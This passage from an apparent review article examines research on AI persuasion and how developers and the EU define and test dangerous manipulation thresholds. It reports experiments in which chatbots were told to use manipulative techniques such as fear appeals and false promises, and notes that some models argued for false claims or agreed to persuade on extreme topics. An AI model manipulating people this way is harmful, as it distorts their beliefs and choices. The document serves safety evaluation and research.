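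GPT-5.2 is the extreme case because it mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. In the repeated-advice experiments, GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false answer when questioned, and these concessions also contributed to the truth advantage. Unlike a confident person's resistance, which should work against any persuader, an advantage that depends on refusals protects only the users of models that refuse.

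On political questions, researchers can fact-check only the supporting claims. In the contest with experts, people's sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and persuasion was about equally associated with both. These are correlations, but they give no sign that listeners filtered out the false claims.

Falsehoods do not seem to be necessary for persuasion either. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose. The chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 19-model experiments, and 95.7% of those claims scored above the accuracy threshold. This result comes from one model at one time, and accurate claims can still be one-sided. But it suggests that the most persuasive conversations in the 19-model experiments lost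 accuracy because of a weakness in those models, and that newer models may be able to supply as many facts without losing accuracy.

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking for information, and nobody has told the chatbot which side to take. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people. Talking to an AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in misinformation by about as much as searching the internet did. In a UK survey by the same team, up to 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had asked an AI for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. The trials show that beliefs can become more accurate without a truth advantage if the model's answers are mostly right. They do not measure that advantage,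 which would require some of the chatbots to argue for falsehoods.

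## What should count as evidence of dangerous persuasive ability

The experiments show that AI can shift beliefs, policy support and some small decisions, but they don't establish how large a shift would be dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU have each defined dangerous persuasion or manipulation in the framework documents they use to decide whether a model is safe to release. None of these documents gives a numerical threshold, such as a shift in points or a share of people persuaded.

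### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion among four kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. It defined a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion the model could provide at almost no cost. Most people never have a long conversation with a good campaigner because it takes a lot of human effort, but an equally good model could offer one to everybody.

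| Risk level | Persuasive ability | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | GPT-4's written messages rivalled those of persuasion experts |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet out-persuaded paid amateurs in a quiz |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | No direct test, though AI out-persuaded professional canvassers |
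| Critical | Can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Nothing close |

Under these rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk level, after safeguards, was medium or lower. The evidence now falls somewhere between medium and high. AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers, but a canvasser isn't a country-wide change agent, and it is unclear what experiment could compare a model with one. OpenAI called the levels speculative.

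In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if there is a plausible route to harm on that scale and tests can measure the ability behind it. Older tools must also be unable to cause the harm at the same scale or cost, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria but did not explain which ones it fails. It also left persuasion off a second list of risks that need more research.

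OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

Researchers can measure persuasion, so measurability is a weak reason for dropping it. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable is a better one. Most of the effect on policy opinions disappears within months, and when a chatbot had led people to believe conspiracy theories, a second conversation quickly reversed the effect. But the consequences of a belief can outlast it. An election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and a fraud victim who sees through the story a week later may never recover the money. Severity is the hardest criterion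 to judge. Persuasion that turned people against a vaccine could in principle lead to thousands of deaths, but no experiment has shown a chatbot doing this. The lack of evidence is a fair reason not to impose strict safeguards yet, but it doesn't justify leaving persuasion off the research list, which OpenAI created for risks that don't yet meet its criteria.

OpenAI's rules may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework because its models were becoming more capable of carrying out cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to a new model.

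### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its rules in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm would reasonably result. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it. It also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn staff before a model reaches the critical level.

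Google DeepMind can release a model that reaches the critical level, but only after it judges that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable and supports that judgement with a structured argument called a safety case. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's last criterion rests on a similar idea, but Google DeepMind uses that idea to decide how much protection to apply and keeps testing for the risk.

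The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also covers harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers of the most capable models must assess this risk, but they set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and choose suitable tests. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) that the code and the AI Act both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. For example, the Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

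The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold, because the company thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic's 2026 analyses of political conversations with Claude measure how often people bring up politics, which helps estimate exposure but doesn't show how far Claude could shift the views of those who do.

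### What the manipulation tests measure

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests a model against its threshold. In an experiment with 610 people in the UK, 421 chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Participants rated their views before and after, and could then donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the flashcards on most measures. Its effect did not differ detectably from that of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not close to the alert threshold, whose value the company did not give.

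The company reports these effects as odds ratios, which are hard to interpret without the underlying shares. If 20% of flashcard readers and a third of chatbot users change sides, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the odds ratio is 2. The ratio is also about 2 if the shares are 2% and 4%. In the first case, about 13 more people per hundred change sides with the chatbot than with the flashcards, compared with 2 more in the second. A threshold based on the odds ratio alone would treat both cases as equally dangerous.

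The experiment was also fairly small. For an outcome that about 30% of people show, comparing groups of 421 and 189 can reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. The comparison between the two Gemini models is probably not much more precise, so finding no detectable difference is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a larger version with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third read flashcards, another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive, and the rest talked to one with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false promises.

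The table compares the two chatbots with the flashcards. "Agreed in principle" means offering to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and "committed money" means giving up or investing part of a bonus.

| Subject | Became surer of their side | Changed sides | Agreed in principle | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More with both chatbots | More with both | More with both | No clear difference |
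| Investments | More with both, most with the manipulative one | More with both | No clear difference | More with both |
| Supplements | Less with the non-manipulative one | More with the manipulative one | No clear difference | No clear difference |

A company that tested only investments would conclude that its model could get people to risk money, but it would conclude the opposite if it tested only supplements. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Given this variation, it makes sense that Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "identified" high-stakes contexts, but a model can then pass tests in the contexts the company chose and still be dangerous in another.

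In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% from the other model, but the two models' effects on policy views did not differ detectably. Counting manipulative replies therefore can't replace measuring how much people's views change. It can still be worth doing, because Akbulut and colleagues consider an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning harmful even when it fails. They also avoid calling their measured effects "manipulative", since some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons.

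Google DeepMind's definition of the threshold requires a *substantial* change of belief, but the researchers count anyone who crosses the midpoint of the scale as having changed sides, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as much as a move from 10 to 90. Average shifts in points, or the share of people who moved by 30 points or more, would match the definition better.

A deeper problem is that the stakes in these studies were low, because researchers can't ethically talk people into serious harm. Participants risked a few pounds or chose between products that didn't exist. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, and reports that the company is looking for ethical ways to test more sensitive subjects, including deeply held beliefs. However good the tests become, applying them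 to a threshold about severe harm will involve some extrapolation.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Researchers have proposed or used several standards for persuasion experiments, including active controls, comparison with skilled humans and delayed follow-ups. Each supports a different claim about danger, so a study that lacks one can still be good evidence for the claims the others support.

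| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can change people's minds | Random assignment, with a control group that chats with an AI about something else |
| The model persuades better than existing methods | Comparison with skilled people or real campaign material |
| The change lasts | A later survey of both the persuaded group and the control group |
| The model can mislead people | Questions with known answers, with the model arguing for true and false ones |
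| The model can change what people do | Observed actions with something at stake |
| The model is influencing a population | Data on how many people meet the persuasion in ordinary use, and its effect on them |

Google DeepMind's tests compare chatbots with one-sided flashcards, which also persuade people. The tests are therefore better evidence of a chatbot's advantage over flashcards than of its total effect. If flashcards move people 5 points and a chatbot moves them 8, the chatbot's total effect is 8 points and its advantage is 3. An experiment that also included an active control would measure both. The total effect matters for estimating how far a chatbot could move voters, while the advantage matters more to a company whose threshold concerns harm that would not have happened without AI.

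A model can add to the danger without being more persuasive than a skilled human. Suppose a canvasser holds ten conversations a day and moves each person 7 points, while a chatbot holds 10,000 and moves each person 5 points. The canvasser's daily total is 70 points and the chatbot's is 50,000. When a harm depends on volume, outperforming experts is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. OpenAI's 2023 definition allowed for this by focusing on persuasion that AI makes cheap.

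Whether a test needs a follow-up measurement depends on the harm. A political campaign needs the effect to last until election day, but a scammer needs the victim to believe the story only until they transfer the money. A safety test for fraud should therefore measure the immediate effect on behaviour, and the result still counts if the belief has faded a month later.

Scoring shifts toward and away from the truth separately also reveals differences that an average hides. Suppose one model moves people 12 points when it argues for true claims and 4 points when it argues for false ones, while another moves them 8 points either way. Both average 8 points, but if people hear each model argue for true and false claims equally often, only the first leaves them better informed on balance. A rule based on the average alone would treat the two models the same and give a developer no credit for making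 its model worse at defending falsehoods.

Questions about policies and values have no correct answer against which to score people's views. Fact-checking misses a misleading selection of true claims, and a search for manipulative techniques may flag an accurate statement because it is frightening.

### The cost of reaching people

The chatbot in the example above needs 10,000 people who are willing to talk to it. In their 2025 framework for assessing persuasion risks, Chen, Kalla and colleagues made this part of the calculation. A message has to reach someone and the person has to accept it, so

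people persuaded = people reached × share of them who change their minds

cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change their minds

Suppose a campaign pays $2 for each click on an advertisement that opens a chatbot, and one in five people who click stays for the conversation. Reaching one person then costs $10. If the conversation persuades 20% of the people it reaches, each convert costs $50. If only one in ten stays, that cost doubles to $100, even though the model is just as persuasive. If one in five stays but only 40% of the original effect remains on election day, each vote costs $125.

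The team used its own experiments and real campaign costs to estimate that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. But it concluded that traditional methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more television time but can't easily find millions more people who want to chat about politics. Chatbots could therefore still influence far fewer voters in total.

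Those experiments used an older model that was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and these did better. In August 2025, they randomly assigned people to watch a 30 to 60 second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, to talk to a chatbot that argued for the same policy, or to watch something unrelated. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

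The chatbots persuaded about 1.5 times as many of the people they reached as the video did (20.3 / 13.5), so they are cheaper per convert only if reaching someone with a conversation costs less than 1.5 times as much as reaching them with the video. A campaign can show a video to someone who is waiting for another one to start, whereas the typical conversation in the experiment lasted seven turns and required the person to write replies. Getting someone to do that outside a paid survey might well cost more than 1.5 times as much as showing them a video.

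On a second issue, the minimum wage, the break-even ratio is about 2.3, but that comparison is weaker. The video failed to play, so the team used an estimate from their earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

### Which model is the most persuasive?

Chen and colleagues tested newer models in November 2025 with 6,157 people. The chatbot always argued against the person's existing view. It was told either simply to persuade or to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 19-model experiments. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people on the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

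| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

A safety test should judge each model by its better result. By that measure, GPT-5 and Claude are level at about 20 points, although the team ranks Claude first on the combined results. A company that had tested these models only with the instruction to use facts would have rated GPT-5 the least persuasive of the four. The estimates are imprecise, and choosing the higher of two noisy results tends to overstate a model's persuasiveness slightly. But the drop for GPT models under the facts instruction appears to be real, because the same instruction also reduced GPT-4.1's effect by 4.4 points in the August experiment.

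These results also cast some doubt on the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts. Shifts were larger in conversations with more calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, but not in conversations that relied more on sources and numbers. The team warns that this is only a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a model may suggest a phone call only after someone has started to agree.

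OpenAI's general approach to testing would help in measuring persuasion, even though the company no longer applies it there. Its 2025 framework calls for testing versions of a model that almost never refuse, with the best available supporting tools and the strongest settings. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. For persuasion, this would mean trying many instructions on each model, and perhaps selecting its best replies with a reward model, before concluding that the model's persuasive ability is low.

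### Simulated people

Testing many instructions on thousands of people is slow and expensive, and OpenAI's framework notes that frequent releases require tests that companies can run at scale. Researchers could instead have a language model play the person being persuaded, which would let them run thousands of conversations overnight, including some that would be unethical with real participants. This only works if simulated people change their minds as real people do.

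Moore and colleagues checked this against the ratings their participants gave after every message from the AI. They compared an ordinary language model playing a person with a simulator they designed as part of a system called PersuasionTrace. The simulator tracks a small network of related beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span supports the belief that social media is making people stupid. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into claims, and the simulator treats each claim as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of particular beliefs. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

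Another language model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and ratings and scored how human they seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0, the new simulator 81.3 and the ordinary language model 64.7. This is encouraging, but seeming human to a language model is easier than predicting how far a particular argument will move real people. The simulator also used a smaller version of GPT-5.4, so it and the judge may model human behavior in some of the same ways.

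The choice of simulator changed the results, which is more worrying for safety tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary language model moved 0.076 toward the side of a persuader that the team calls naive, while the new simulator moved 0.069 away from it. The ranking of leading models as persuaders also depended on the simulator. A developer could therefore get a reassuring or alarming result just by choosing a different simulator.

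*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked each model to play the original poster and decide whether a reply had changed its view.

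The models were wrong in 41 to 46% of cases, when guessing would have been wrong in 50%. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Some models accepted far too many replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, accepted about three quarters of those that had failed to persuade the real poster. GLM-4.7 instead rejected too many, including about 60% of the replies that had succeeded.

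People might also be bad at guessing which reply changed a stranger's mind, so the low scores don't prove that models are worse at this than humans. But the models' errors were partly systematic, so they can't be expected to cancel out when a simulation averages over many individuals. People were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new material, whereas the models tended to pick replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' guesses also matched one another more than any of them matched the human responses, so averaging several models would leave much of the shared bias in place.

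Simulated conversations may change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the simulated people responded differently.

Simulation is still useful for choosing which instructions to test on real people. A developer could try 200 sets of instructions on several simulators, then test the best five and a few chosen at random on real people. Comparing the two groups would show whether the simulators had picked instructions that are more persuasive. But a low score from simulated people shouldn't be enough to declare a model safe.

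### From one conversation to a population

In the contest with experts, the average AI conversation shifted agreement by 12.9 points on the day and 1.9 points at the follow-up ten months later. If 1% of a population had conversations that worked equally well, and these affected nobody else, the population's average would shift by about 0.13 points on the day (0.01 × 12.9) and 0.02 points ten months later (0.01 × 1.9). The chatbot would have to reach about 8% of people to move the average by one point on the day, and about 53% for a one-point shift to remain after ten months.

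A chatbot campaign that reached a different 1% of people every month for ten months could do more. By the end, the earlier groups would have lost much of their shift, but the latest would have kept nearly all of it. The total shift would be between 0.19 points, if every group's shift had fallen to 1.9 points, and 1.29 points, if no group had lost any.

These averages measure support for a policy, but the effect on an election depends on how many people change their vote. In an electorate of 10 million, conversations that reached 1% of voters would reach 100,000 people. If the conversations raised a candidate's share among those people by 2.1 percentage points, as they did for Harris in the US experiment, the candidate would gain about 2,100 votes. On an obscure ballot measure, they might plausibly persuade 10% of the people they reached, or 10,000 voters. Either number could decide a very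 close contest but would not change the result of most others.

A population average is the wrong measure for some dangers. The EU's definition includes the manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions, but a national average would not reveal that a chatbot had persuaded one general or central banker, or had seriously harmed a few vulnerable users. For these risks, the share of people whose beliefs change by a large amount is more informative than the average change.

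There is a good case for basing safety tests on how persuasive a model can be at most, regardless of how many people it reaches now, because exposure can change much faster than a company can run a new experiment. The team that tested covert persuasion nearly doubled its reach in a few weeks, mainly by changing what its platform displayed. A company with a billion users could change a hidden instruction for all of them in a day. Anyone who obtained a copy of the model could also remove its safeguards, so a test that relies on the model refusing would underestimate the danger.

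Refusals still affect how a model behaves in ordinary use, and companies differ widely in how often their models refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The test measures only whether models attempt persuasion, so it doesn't show whether Gemini's arguments would have changed anyone's mind.

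Claims about present harm need a different standard. A laboratory result of 12.9 points justifies preparing safeguards, but it can't show that chatbots are swaying an election, because the researchers paid every participant to have the conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguments barely moved anyone, which is better evidence about that method in ordinary use. It doesn't show that the underlying models are safe, since the same models were highly persuasive when they argued openly. If developers reported both a model's strongest effect in testing and how often users have conversations in which such an effect could occur, outsiders could judge the two separately.
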